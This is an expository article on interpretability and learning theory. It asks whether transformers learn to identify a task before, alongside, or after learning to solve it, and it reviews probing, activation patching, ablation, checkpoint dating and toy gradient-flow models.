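# Whether Task Selection Forms Before, Alongside or After Task-Specific Solvers in Transformer Training

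## What task selection and task solving are

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, until those probabilities fit the data. The data often mix many tasks, usually without labels showing which task each sequence belongs to. To do well on such a task mixture, a network must fit its answers to the task at hand. Task selection means identifying the task and making later computation depend on it, while task solving means computing the answer. It is an open question which of these abilities forms first during training, and few experiments have set out to answer it.

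### A hidden rule on bit strings

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, gave language models a mixture that keeps the two abilities apart on paper. Each prompt holds a few worked examples, in which two five-digit binary numbers lead to a third, and ends with a new pair to complete. One logical operator produces every result in the prompt, and the prompt does not name it. AND gives 1 where both digits are 1, OR where at least one is, XOR where exactly one is. NAND, NOR and XNOR are the negations of these three. Here are the first three operators on three pairs of numbers:

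| Pair | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10100 and 01010 | 00000 | 11110 | 11110 |
| 11000 and 10001 | 10000 | 11001 | 01001 |
| 01110 and 00101 | 00100 | 01111 | 01011 |

Suppose the only example in a prompt is the top pair with the result 11110. This rules out AND and all three negated operators, but it fits OR and XOR equally well, because they differ only where both digits are 1 and this pair has no such place. If the query is the bottom pair, four digits of the answer are certain and the middle one is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A second example, the middle pair with the result 01001, rules out OR, so the operator is XOR and the answer is 01011. Getting this answer requires both working out from the examples that the operator is XOR and knowing what XOR does.

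Probability theory puts this in one line:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | D)

Here D is the set of worked examples, x the query, y a candidate answer and z a candidate task, in this case one of the six operators. p(z | D) is the probability that z is the hidden task, given the examples, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that y is the answer to x if z is the task. Σ_z adds the products of these two probabilities over all candidate tasks. If all operators were equally likely beforehand, then after the single ambiguous example p(z | D) is one half each for OR and XOR and zero for the rest, so the answers 01111 and 01011 each have a probability of one half.

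*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general form of this equation to explain in-context learning, the ability of a trained language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The paper proves that, if the candidate tasks differ enough, the probability concentrates on the right one as examples accumulate, and it describes the task as "selected" in that sense. The shorter form above also assumes that the examples affect the answer only through z and that the query alone gives no hint of the task. The second assumption is reasonable for the prompts used by Han and colleagues, who kept the inputs alike across tasks. A network may also use only the most probable task instead of averaging over all of them, and *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023)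 considers both possibilities.

Xie and colleagues assumed that the language model fits its training distribution exactly, so their proof is about that distribution. The equation describes behaviour, and any system that outputs the right probabilities satisfies it, whatever happens inside. Its two terms therefore need not correspond to two components, a selector followed by a solver.

A counterexample with the bit strings is a network that takes each digit pair in the query, finds the same pair in an earlier example and copies the result beneath it. After the two examples above, it has seen all four possible pairs, so it answers 01011 correctly without identifying the rule as XOR. It would do as well on NAND. With only the ambiguous example, it has nothing to copy for a pair of ones, which is where the equation assigns even odds. Copying and identifying the operator give different results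 on some other prompts. If the top pair comes with the result 00000, only AND among the six operators fits, so a network that identifies the operator can predict a 1 for a pair of ones without having seen that pair, but the copying network cannot.

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary transformers with "explicit" models, which have the two components built in and must compress the examples into a bottleneck that represents the task before they predict. The explicit models performed no better. Mittal and colleagues conjectured that, where the task is hard to infer, shortcuts make it possible to predict without inferring it. Han and colleagues suggested instead that the bottleneck adds nothing new because ordinary transformers already encode the task. Equal scores are consistent with both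 explanations, so choosing between them requires looking inside the network.

### Generic and task-specific solvers

The copying network is a generic solver, a computation that does passably on every task without distinguishing between them. A task-specific solver gives correct answers for one task and is not shared by all of them. For example, a network might store the four-line table for AND in its weights and use it only on AND prompts.

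Some generic solvers are cruder and ignore the examples entirely. In a mixture of AND, OR and XOR in equal shares, with random digits, the best blind guess is 0 for a pair of zeros and 1 for every other pair, since two of the three operators output 1 for each of those pairs. This guess is identical to OR and gets three in four digits right on average. A network that had learned only this guess would complete all OR prompts correctly, about a quarter of XOR prompts and roughly 3 per cent of AND prompts. An observer might well conclude that a solver for OR had formed before any selector. Adding the three negated operators to the mixture prevents this mistake, because exactly three of the six operators then output 1 for every pair of digits, and a blind guess is right only half the time.

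In a less artificial experiment, on regression, Han and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict a number from sixteen inputs, of which only four mattered. The hidden task was defined by which four they were. A solver specific to the right four inputs can bring its error close to zero with four examples, while a generic solver has to fit all sixteen dimensions and in the worst case needs sixteen examples. An observer can therefore tell the two kinds of solver apart by behaviour alone, by comparing their error curves.

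Whether the solver came first can depend on what counts as solving. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the current state sets the odds for the next. Soon after training began, the networks predicted the next state from how often each state had appeared in the sequence so far, before they showed any sign of identifying the chain. When the set of chains was small, the networks later learned to identify the chain and recall its transition probabilities from their weights. Solving came first if it includes the early frequency-based prediction, but if it means recalling a particular chain's probabilities, we have to compare when the networks learned to do that with when they learned to identify the chain.

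### Tasks the prompt names and tasks it leaves to be inferred

A prompt can also state its task, with the word AND or the instruction to find the first noun in a sentence. Selection then requires only reading a token and making the rest of the computation depend on it, without weighing evidence. When Han and colleagues added such information to their prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, average accuracy on the bit strings rose from 26 to 57 per cent. On a companion set of tasks, which involved picking out the first noun, verb or other part of speech, it rose only from 26 to 34 per cent, although the task could then be identified almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. The model seems to have identified the task but still been unable to carry it out. Han and colleagues were cautious about how well tasks could be identified this way, because naming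 the operator in the prompt made the bit-string tasks easy to tell apart even in the earliest layers, where the measure may have registered little more than the different wording.

A model may use different components to recognize a task named in the prompt than to infer one from examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models on the same tasks, given either through examples or through written instructions, and identified the twenty attention heads (components described below) that contributed most in each case. The two sets shared seven heads in the three-billion-parameter models and four in the eight-billion-parameter ones. Instruction-based representations were also much more effective in models that had gone through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow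 instructions, while example-based ones were already effective before it. An experiment that labels every prompt with a task token may therefore measure when a different selector forms, rather than the one that infers tasks from examples.

### The parts of a transformer

At each token's position a transformer carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token and accumulates results as computation proceeds. The network processes it in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which fetch information from other positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network that transforms what is present at one position. Both add their output to the stream. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*,

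h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, m_ℓ the MLP's output and a_{ℓj} the output of attention head j in that layer. Researchers call all these intermediate values activations. Activations change with every prompt; weights change only in training.

Han and colleagues found the task most readable in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that earlier layers identify the task and later ones carry it out. This order within a single pass through a trained network doesn't show which layers acquired their function first in training. A late layer could learn to compute AND long before an early one learns to recognise that AND is the task.

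An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed them. The copying network in the bit-string example works in much the same way. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a more abstract version in three language models that had to use invented words such as "foo" and "bar" as labels for sentences. A set of heads in the upper layers compares the class of the new sentence (a complaint, say) with the classes of the earlier ones and copies the label of the match.

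### Tools for finding a selector

To track task selection and task solving through training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive moments, and run the same tests on each. One such test uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information, such as task identity, from the activations. For a simple probe, Han and colleagues collected activations from 100 prompts per task, gave each activation the majority label of its ten nearest neighbours, and called the share of correct labels task decodability (TD). A high TD shows that the activations contain information about task identity, but not that later layers use it.

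Ablation and activation patching test whether a model uses a given component or its activations. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with an average, to see what fails. Gao and Gao compared the resulting damage with the damage from removing random heads in the same layers. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see whether behaviour changes to match. Gao and Gao did this with pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place, such as a single sentence or label, so any change in the answer comes from that difference. The size of effect and the controls needed to say that a selector has formed depend on the dating method.

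Two 2023 papers used patching to show that a trained language model can represent a task in a single vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran models on a set of examples followed by a dummy query, took the activation at the last token in a middle layer, and patched it into a run with a new query and no examples. Across 18 simple tasks, this preserved some 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models reached with examples, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with neither examples nor patch. When the prompt's examples turned verbs into the past tense but the patched vector was for turning them into gerunds, the model produced the gerund 95 per cent of the time. Hendel and colleagues called the patched activation a task vector, borrowing the term from Ilharco and colleagues, who had used it for directions in weight space.

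Todd and colleagues, working at the same time, built their vector from the outputs of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over a task's prompts, inserted that average into the model as it read prompts whose examples had shuffled labels, and measured how far this restored correct answers. They then summed the average outputs of the most effective heads. Ten heads were enough in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Adding the sum to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. They named the sum a function vector and said that it triggers a procedure elsewhere in the model rather than performing the task itself.

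These results are better evidence for a division between selecting and solving than the equation is, because they come from experiments that intervened on the mechanism. The tasks were simple, though, and Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token answers. Failing to find a task vector is also weak evidence that a network has no selector. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch and found that task identity could be weakly represented, or spread over several places, in networks that handled their tasks well. Both 2023 papers examined fully trained models, so they provide no evidence about which ability formed first.

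### Three possible orders

The selector may form first, so that activations already differ by task while the answers are no better than a generic solver's. It may form alongside the task-specific solvers, so that the network gets better at distinguishing tasks and at solving them at the same time. Or the solvers may form first, so that the network can apply XOR when a name or a patched vector specifies the task, but cannot yet identify XOR from examples.

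People care about the order because they take it as a clue to whether selection is a separate module or develops from the solvers. Han and colleagues, for instance, saw task clusters and task-specific solutions emerge together in their small transformer and suggested that the two depend on each other, which is an inference from the timing they measured.

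## How to date a selector and a solver across checkpoints

Deciding which ability came first means comparing two dates, and each date depends on how researchers measure it. Han and colleagues, for instance, compared maps of their small transformer's activations with its error curves and concluded that task selection and task solving emerged together. These two kinds of evidence have different biases. Most such biases have a known direction, so researchers can at least work out which order the biases would favour.

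### Decodable, used, expressed

In the bit-string mixture, decodability dates from the first checkpoint at which a probe can read from the activations whether the operator is AND or OR. Use dates from the first checkpoint at which later computation depends on that information, so that patching in activations from OR prompts makes the network treat an AND prompt as OR. Expression dates from the first checkpoint at which the right answer appears in the output. These dates are easy to confuse, but decodability alone cannot date a selector, because a selector must make later computation depend on the task.

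The three dates can be far apart. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for all three in Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints throughout training. At step 1,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint in the study, a linear probe could already read the target variable almost perfectly at all six model sizes. The largest model's own answer scores began near chance and became good only at the last checkpoint. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the residual stream had no more effect than adding random directions of the same length.

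That last result is weaker evidence than it looks about whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Later layers may not use the direction that the probe uses to separate the two classes, and Xun did not test this by replacing one task's activations with another's. The study also has no untrained network for comparison, so some of what the probe could read early in training may have been present before training began.

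A network can also use information that a probe cannot easily decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers as they counted objects in images. Patching the middle-layer activations at the objects changed the count, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, the probe succeeded but patching had no effect. A study that patches only where its probe does best can therefore miss a working selector. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied a language model that had to infer its conversation partner's expertise. The probe worked best at layer 8, but patching did not have much effect until near layer 36. Both papers compare layers of trained networks, so they bear on where to measure rather than on which date comes first in training.

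### When the output matrix lags behind

Expression has a complication of its own, because a network's answers pass through an output matrix that is itself still changing. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this matrix, which they call the readout, in Pythia. It has one row of weights, w_v, for every token v. The network multiplies that row by the final hidden state h, which is the residual stream after the last layer and a final normalisation, to get the token's score, or logit: ℓ_v = h · w_v. Between two checkpoints the score changes by

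Δℓ_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

An answer can thus improve because the hidden state changed, the matrix changed, or both, and the logits alone do not show which.

He and colleagues separated these causes with a readout swap. They kept the hidden state from checkpoint t and decoded it with the matrix from checkpoint s. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the margin

m = h⁽ᵗ⁾ · (w⁽ˢ⁾_are − w⁽ˢ⁾_is)

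is positive when that combination prefers the correct verb. At step 1,000, the one-billion-parameter Pythia preferred "is" under its own matrix, but the same hidden state gave "are" under the final matrix. A linear probe for the subject's number, singular or plural, bypasses every matrix and tests what the hidden state contains.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 512, the probe identified grammatical number with 93 per cent accuracy, while the model's output chose the right verb half the time, which is chance. By step 2,000 both were at 100 per cent. The same probe scored only 60 per cent at step 0, before any training, so most of its accuracy above chance came from the model's training. In a parallel test, probes given only the prompt tokens, or random numbers instead of hidden states, stayed near chance. The hidden state therefore contained the information before the output reflected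 it. The length of the gap is uncertain because the output had already improved at step 1,000, the next checkpoint compared. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", probe and output improved together.

The matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through pretraining. Breaking it down into shared directions showed that six measures of change in them peaked together in this window. The matrix's immaturity probably does not fully explain the lag on verbs, though, since no other intermediate matrix beat chance on the step-512 hidden states. Swaps on ordinary text give more direct evidence that the matrix lags. In the one-billion-parameter model, the step-1,000 matrix lowered the prediction loss of step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). But only 2.3 per cent of that test text was English, and on English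 the same swap raised the loss. The best matrix for English lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats.

The date of expression can move for reasons unrelated to a task. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models from the same initial weights on the same data in the same order, varying only the learning rate of the output matrix, which they set to 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal rate. The early gap between what a probe could read and what the output expressed was larger when the matrix learned more slowly. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others, while final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting had one run, and the probe predicted how common the next word was, not which task the prompt posed. Changing the learning rate also changed the hidden states, not just the matrix.

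If a study dates the selector with a probe and the solvers by the model's answers, it may find the selector first in the early window even if both formed together. This is because a probe can detect the task before the output matrix has been trained enough to produce correct answers. A fairer comparison probes for both the task and the correct answer, or measures both abilities from behaviour.

### Where in the prompt to measure

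Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a similar difference within a single prompt between where a task can be decoded and where the model can use it. They gave Gemma 3 models of three sizes worked examples in a "Q:" and "A:" format. Linear probes could tell 14 tasks apart almost perfectly at nearly every formatting token, and their accuracy stayed high on a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary. The researchers then patched the activation at each of these tokens into the same place in a prompt without examples. For most tasks, only the activation at the colon just before the answer made the model perform the task.

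This finding compares positions in the prompt of fully trained models, so it doesn't show that task identity becomes decodable before it becomes usable during training. It does show how researchers could wrongly infer that order from a checkpoint study. If they probe and patch at the newline before "A", they will find at every checkpoint that task identity is decodable but unused there, even in a model that selects tasks well two tokens later, at the colon.

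A failed patch is also weak evidence that selection is absent. On two counting tasks, vectors from the right colon recovered less than half the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggested that such tasks need intermediate steps that the models do not condense into one activation. A study that relies on one patched vector would date the selector for these tasks too late, or never find it.

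### Probing for task identity

In a full dating procedure, researchers repeat the same tests at every checkpoint. They probe each layer for task identity, compare the model's loss on each task with the best generic predictor's loss, ablate candidate components and patch activations between tasks. They fix their thresholds beforehand and repeat the training run from several random seeds.

For the probe, task decodability (TD), the nearest-neighbour score introduced earlier, has the advantage that it needs no training of its own. Let S be the set of activations h that Han and colleagues recorded at the token just before the answer, N = 100 for each task z, and let the guess ẑ be the majority label among the k = 10 nearest neighbours of h in the rest of S. The score for layer ℓ is the share of correct guesses:

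TD_ℓ = (1/|S|) · Σ_{(h,z) ∈ S} 1[ẑ = z]

The term 1[ẑ = z] is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Han and colleagues computed the score in every layer and took the highest, so TD = max_ℓ TD_ℓ. With six operators, the score is about one sixth when the activations contain no information about the task. Taking the highest score across many layers raises this baseline slightly, which researchers can avoid by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and scoring it on another.

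TD also depends on which tasks are in the mixture. Han and colleagues warned that the measure means little unless the tasks are similar enough to confuse. Translation and arithmetic prompts differ in nearly every word, so a probe will separate them whether or not the network selects a task. Naming the task in the prompt has the same effect. In both cases, the selector appears to form earlier than it does.

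Even the bit strings leak some information about the operator. On random inputs, a quarter of the result digits are 1 under AND and NOR, half under XOR and XNOR, and three quarters under OR and NAND. Someone who only counts the ones in the results can sort the six operators into these three pairs and, with enough examples, identify up to half of them correctly. An untrained network may pass along something close to this count. A probe that receives only the prompt's tokens controls for such leaks.

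Untrained networks can come surprisingly close to passing a probe. In a task that He and colleagues used, the model reads that two people went to a store and that one of them gave something away, and has to name the recipient. A probe told whether the recipient was the first or the second name with 93 per cent accuracy at step 0. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested eight language models on geometric constraints, and for one of its two probe targets random weights scored 0.676 to 0.690 on a scale that ends at 1, against 0.718 to 0.739 after pretraining. A threshold of 0.65 would have dated that ability to before the first training step. What counts is therefore the gain over step 0, for instance

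s = (TD − TD₀) / (1 − TD₀)

where TD₀ is the untrained network's score.

### Measuring solvers against a generic predictor

For solvers the natural measure is the loss on each task, compared with that of the best predictor that does not know the task. If L_gen is that predictor's loss, L_opt the loss of a predictor that knows the task, and L the network's own, then

g = (L_gen − L) / (L_gen − L_opt)

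is the share of the gap that the network has closed. Averaging over tasks can hide a solver that formed early for only one of them, so each task needs its own g.

The informative prompts are those whose examples identify the operator but omit a digit pair in the query, like the earlier prompt with the single result 00000, which is consistent only with AND. Once the examples have shown all four pairs, a network can predict perfectly by copying each pair's earlier result, and L_gen then equals L_opt.

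A low g still does not show that the solvers are missing. Suppose a network has stored the tables of all six operators but cannot select the one that applies. If it weights them equally, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every digit, with a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) per digit. A network that has stored nothing and guesses uniformly has the same loss. Solvers can therefore go undetected until selection begins to work, and the study will then date them too late, as if selection had formed first or both had formed together.

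To find hidden solvers, researchers have to supply the task. They can name it in the prompt, but the network can use the name only if its training included such names, and that training may produce a different selector. They can also patch in a task vector from a later checkpoint, but the earlier network may represent tasks along other directions. He and colleagues ran into a related problem with the final output matrix. Applying it to step-1,000 hidden states raised verb accuracy from 80 to 92.5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 57 per cent after they rotated the matrix to match the earlier one as closely as possible. If a network solves the task once it has been supplied, the solver exists, but a failure may only mean that the network could not use the supplied signal.

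### Patching and ablation

To date when the network starts using the selector, researchers patch the average activation from OR prompts into an AND prompt, layer by layer, at the token before the answer. For the query 01110 and 00101, AND gives 00100 and OR gives 01111. If the answer changes to 01111, the network has switched tasks. A garbled answer shows only that the patch did damage. A suitable score is the share of patched outputs that match the intended target, which *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used. A rise in loss after patching is more ambiguous. As controls, a patch from another AND prompt should leave the answer unchanged, and a random vector of the same length should not produce 01111. When the patch goes into a prompt without examples, the score also needs a baseline. For example, Yang and colleagues reported a squared error of about 0.25 with a task vector in one of their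 small regression transformers, compared with about 1.2 for random prediction.

Patching cannot date a selector's use to before the network's first task-dependent behaviour. It can switch the answer from AND's to OR's only if the network already computes something different for the two tasks, so a complete selector with no solvers to select will fail every patching test that measures answers. A finding that use and solving began together may therefore be partly a result of the method.

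Ablation tests whether the network needs a component. If two heads both pass on task identity, removing either one may change little, because the other still passes it on. A study that removes heads one at a time will then date the selector too late and may conclude that the solvers came first. Removing groups of heads together reduces this risk but is more likely to damage the network in general, so the effect should be compared with that of removing random groups of the same size.

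*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) combines probing and ablation. To test whether a network computes a hypothesised variable, circuit probing freezes the weights and learns a mask over the neurons in one attention or MLP block. The mask switches off as many neurons as possible while keeping the output of the rest clustered by the value of the variable. The remaining neurons are the candidate circuit. A nearest-neighbour classifier, given one example output per value, tests how well the circuit computes the variable, and ablating the circuit tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

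Lepori and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute (a² + b) mod 113. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose slowly until epoch 10,000 and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500. Ordinary probes could decode a² almost from the start, while circuit probing showed the circuit for a² forming gradually and passing 90 per cent accuracy before epoch 10,000. They also tested for b², which the task does not need. At the end of training, ordinary probes decoded b² perfectly, since it can be computed from b, but circuit probing scored 54.9 per cent, where chance was 50. Removing the neurons that the mask had selected for b² also ruined the model's answers, so ablation alone would have misled them into thinking the model used b².

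In another experiment, a token at the start of the prompt specified one of two arithmetic tasks that shared one intermediate variable and differed in another. Ablating the circuit for the shared variable cut accuracy to about 4 per cent on both tasks. Ablating the circuit for the first task's own variable cut accuracy to 3 per cent on that task and 28 per cent on the second. Ablating the one for the second task's variable cut accuracy to 5 per cent on the second task and 48 per cent on the first. The method can thus distinguish shared from task-specific computation, though ablating one task's circuit also considerably reduces accuracy on the other task. It could in principle track a selector across checkpoints if task identity were the variable. Lepori and colleagues did not try this, and their task token would have made identity trivial to decode.

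### Checkpoints, thresholds and seeds

Each onset is known only to within the gap between two checkpoints. If both abilities first pass their thresholds at step 2,000 and the previous checkpoint was at step 1,000, either may have led by up to 1,000 steps. Coarse checkpoints can therefore make abilities that formed in sequence look simultaneous. Early changes are fast, so a sensible first grid is step 0 plus powers of two, the spacing He and colleagues mostly used in their small runs. Researchers can then repeat the run with the same seed and data order, saving more often around the steps where the changes appeared.

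They also need a rule for when an ability counts as present. To date when categories of words became readable from the output matrix, He and colleagues required accuracy of at least max(0.55, acc₀ + 0.05), where acc₀ is the accuracy at step 0, at three successive checkpoints. The rule discounts what was readable before training and ignores brief spikes. It doesn't settle how high the bar should be, and the order can depend on that. In the following invented example, the selector's score is s, from prompts with examples only, and the solver's score is g, with the task supplied:

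| Training step | Selector score s | Solver score g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 8,000 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 16,000 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the selector appears at step 1,000 and the solver at step 2,000. With 0.4, both appear at step 2,000. With 0.8, the solver appears at step 4,000 and the selector at step 8,000. The order reverses because the selector starts improving earlier but improves more slowly. Fixing the threshold in advance stops researchers from picking the order they prefer, but the result still depends on which threshold they fixed. A score of 0.5 for clustering also doesn't represent the same amount of progress as a score of 0.5 for loss. It is safer to publish both curves and claim an order only where it holds over a wide range of thresholds.

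Some curves have no clear onset. Xun fixed every threshold in advance and still found that 66 of 191 series tended to move backwards over training, so their first threshold crossing means little.

Random seeds, which set the initial weights and often the order of the data, can shift when both the selector and the solver appear. Researchers should calculate the lag between the two within each run, because averaging the curves across runs first turns sudden jumps at different times into a gradual slope and can make the selector and solver seem to form together. Han and colleagues trained their small transformer from five seeds. If the selector and solver were equally likely to form first in each run, all five runs would still agree one time in sixteen by chance.

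## What learning theory predicts about the order

Even a model with three trainable numbers predicts an order. The one below, invented for illustration, is far simpler than a transformer, but its equations have exact solutions. As in more realistic models, the selector multiplies the difference between the solvers, so neither the selector nor that difference has any effect without the other.

### A toy model with three parameters

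Two tasks, z = +1 and z = −1, occur equally often. The input x is a random number with E[x²] = 1, meaning that its square averages 1, and the correct answer is

y = (c + z)x

where c is a constant. If c is 3, one task is to multiply x by 4 and the other is to multiply it by 2. The model answers

ŷ = (m + g·z·d)x

Here m is the number by which the generic solver multiplies every input, and its best value is 3. The two task-specific solvers multiply by m + d and m − d, so d is half the difference between them. The selector g sets how strongly the task sign affects the answer. At g = 0 the model treats both tasks alike.

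The model's error is [(c − m) + z(1 − gd)]x. Squaring it produces a cross term with a factor of z, which averages to zero because both signs are equally common. Half the mean squared error is therefore

L = ½[(m − c)² + (gd − 1)²]

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

dm/dt = c − m

dg/dt = d(1 − gd)

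dd/dt = g(1 − gd)

The equation for m contains neither g nor d, so the generic solver learns independently. The other two parameters need each other. Telling the tasks apart does not lower the loss while the two solvers are the same, and a difference between the solvers does not lower it while nothing selects between them. If both start near zero, both start slowly. With m = 0 and g = d = 0.01 at the outset, training goes as follows:

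| Time t | Gap closed by generic solver m | g and d (equal here) | Product gd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The product u = gd obeys du/dt = 2u(1 − u), so it follows an S-shaped curve and reaches one half at t = ½ ln 9,999 ≈ 4.6. By then m has closed 99 per cent of its gap. The generic solver forms first, and the selector and the specialised solvers then grow together.

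The selector parameter g and the solver parameter d rise together even when one has a head start. Both g² and d² change at the rate 2gd(1 − gd), so g² − d² stays constant during training. If both parameters start between 0 and 0.1, their squares never differ by more than 0.01, and when one reaches 0.5 the other is already at about 0.49 or higher. In this model, a selector can be far ahead of the solvers late in training only if it started large. If g learns four times as fast as d, it ends up about twice as large, but both still reach half their final values at nearly the same time.

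Giving one parameter a head start does speed up the other. If either g or d starts at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the product reaches one half at t ≈ 2.9. If either is held at 1, as if the selector (g) or the solvers (d) were already complete, only the other has to grow, and the product reaches one half at t ≈ 0.68. So supplying the task should speed up the solvers, and supplying the solvers should speed up the selector.

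In this model, probing and patching would give different times for when task selection forms. Because z is an input to the model, a probe can decode task identity perfectly at t = 0, when g is only 0.01. Patching in the opposite sign of z changes the answer by 2gdx, which is close to zero until about t = 3.

The model's timing depends partly on a simplification: it receives z ready-made, whereas a transformer usually has to infer the task from examples. Suppose a third parameter e, for how well the network encodes the task, multiplies the other two, so that the answer is (m + e·g·z·d)x. If all three start at 0.01, their product reaches one half at t ≈ 99. If e starts at 0.5, because an untrained network already represents the task to some degree, it gets there at t ≈ 8. The generic solver's lead can therefore be very long or fairly short, depending on how well the network encodes the task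 before training.

The other simplification is that the selector and the difference between solvers both start small. The prediction that the generic solver comes first holds only if they do. When g = d = 0.5 at the start, their product reaches one half at t ≈ 0.55, before the generic solver closes half its gap at t ≈ 0.69.

### A gate between two predictors

A selector can also choose between two complete predictors. Let π_a and π_b be the probabilities that they give to the correct answer, and let a gate θ between 0 and 1 mix them:

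π̂ = θπ_a + (1 − θ)π_b

The usual loss for a language model is L = −ln π̂, and its derivative gives the direction in which training moves the gate:

−∂L/∂θ = (π_a − π_b)/π̂

Gibson and colleagues used this argument to explain how circuits in a small transformer compete. It matters here mainly because it implies that a gate receives no training signal as long as its two predictors perform equally well.

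Suppose the bit-string mixture has one predictor for OR and one for XOR, with θ at 0.5. If both predictors are untrained and give each digit a probability of 0.5, the gradient on θ is zero. If, later in training, the OR predictor gives the correct digit for a pair of ones in an OR prompt a probability of 0.9 and the XOR predictor gives it 0.1, the gradient is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 towards OR. In an XOR prompt it is 1.6 towards XOR, so the two cancel if all prompts share a single θ, while a gate that depends on the examples can move towards OR in OR prompts and towards XOR in XOR prompts. Even perfect solvers would train this gate only on pairs of ones, the only inputs on which OR and XOR differ.

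The predictors' training also depends on the gate. As Gibson and colleagues pointed out, the gradient for predictor a is multiplied by θ and the gradient for b by 1 − θ. When θ is one half on every prompt, both predictors get the same training from both tasks. If they start out identical, they stay identical, so something other than the gate has to make them differ first. Small differences in the initial weights can do this if training amplifies them.

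The gradient for attention in a transformer has a similar form. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) proves that in softmax attention, the signal to a position's attention weight depends on how useful the information at that position is compared with the weighted average over all positions. If the information at every position is equally useful, there is no signal to increase the weight on any one of them. The paper conjectures that other mechanisms that route information by content behave the same way.

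Attention need not mature last. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) cites a result by Agarwal and colleagues that attention weights tend to stabilise early in training, while the value vectors, which hold the information attention fetches, continue to improve. Small differences between values may be enough to fix where attention goes, long before the values are accurate. If we judge by stability, the selecting part would then come first. However, the result concerns attention in general, and an attention pattern can stop changing without selecting a task.

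### Gated linear networks

Adding gates to linear networks makes them more like real networks and still allows exact analysis. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied networks in which gates switch whole pathways on or off for each input. Each pathway is linear, but the switching lets the network compute nonlinear functions. Saxe and colleagues specified the gates in advance as part of the dataset, so their theory cannot predict when task selection forms. It does predict which solvers form fastest when selection is perfect from the start.

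In their main example, a network has M input domains and M output domains and must map each input domain to each output domain, which makes M² tasks. The weights for one input domain are trained only on tasks that use that domain, while the shared hidden layer is trained on all of them. If B₁ is the strength of the input and output weights and B₂ is the strength of the hidden layer, MB₁² − B₂² stays constant during training, much like g² − d² in the toy model. The hidden layer's strength therefore grows about √M times as much as the other layers' strength. Simulations with seven domains matched this prediction.

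Saxe and colleagues then compared networks that shared different amounts of computation between tasks. More sharing always made learning faster, so when several arrangements could solve the tasks, the one with the most sharing dominated. They called this effect a neural race. It gives a reason beyond the toy model to expect a generic solver to form before specialised ones, since every task trains the generic solver. As in the toy model, the result depends on small initial weights. With large ones, the error fell smoothly instead of in stages, and the network learned no shared representation.

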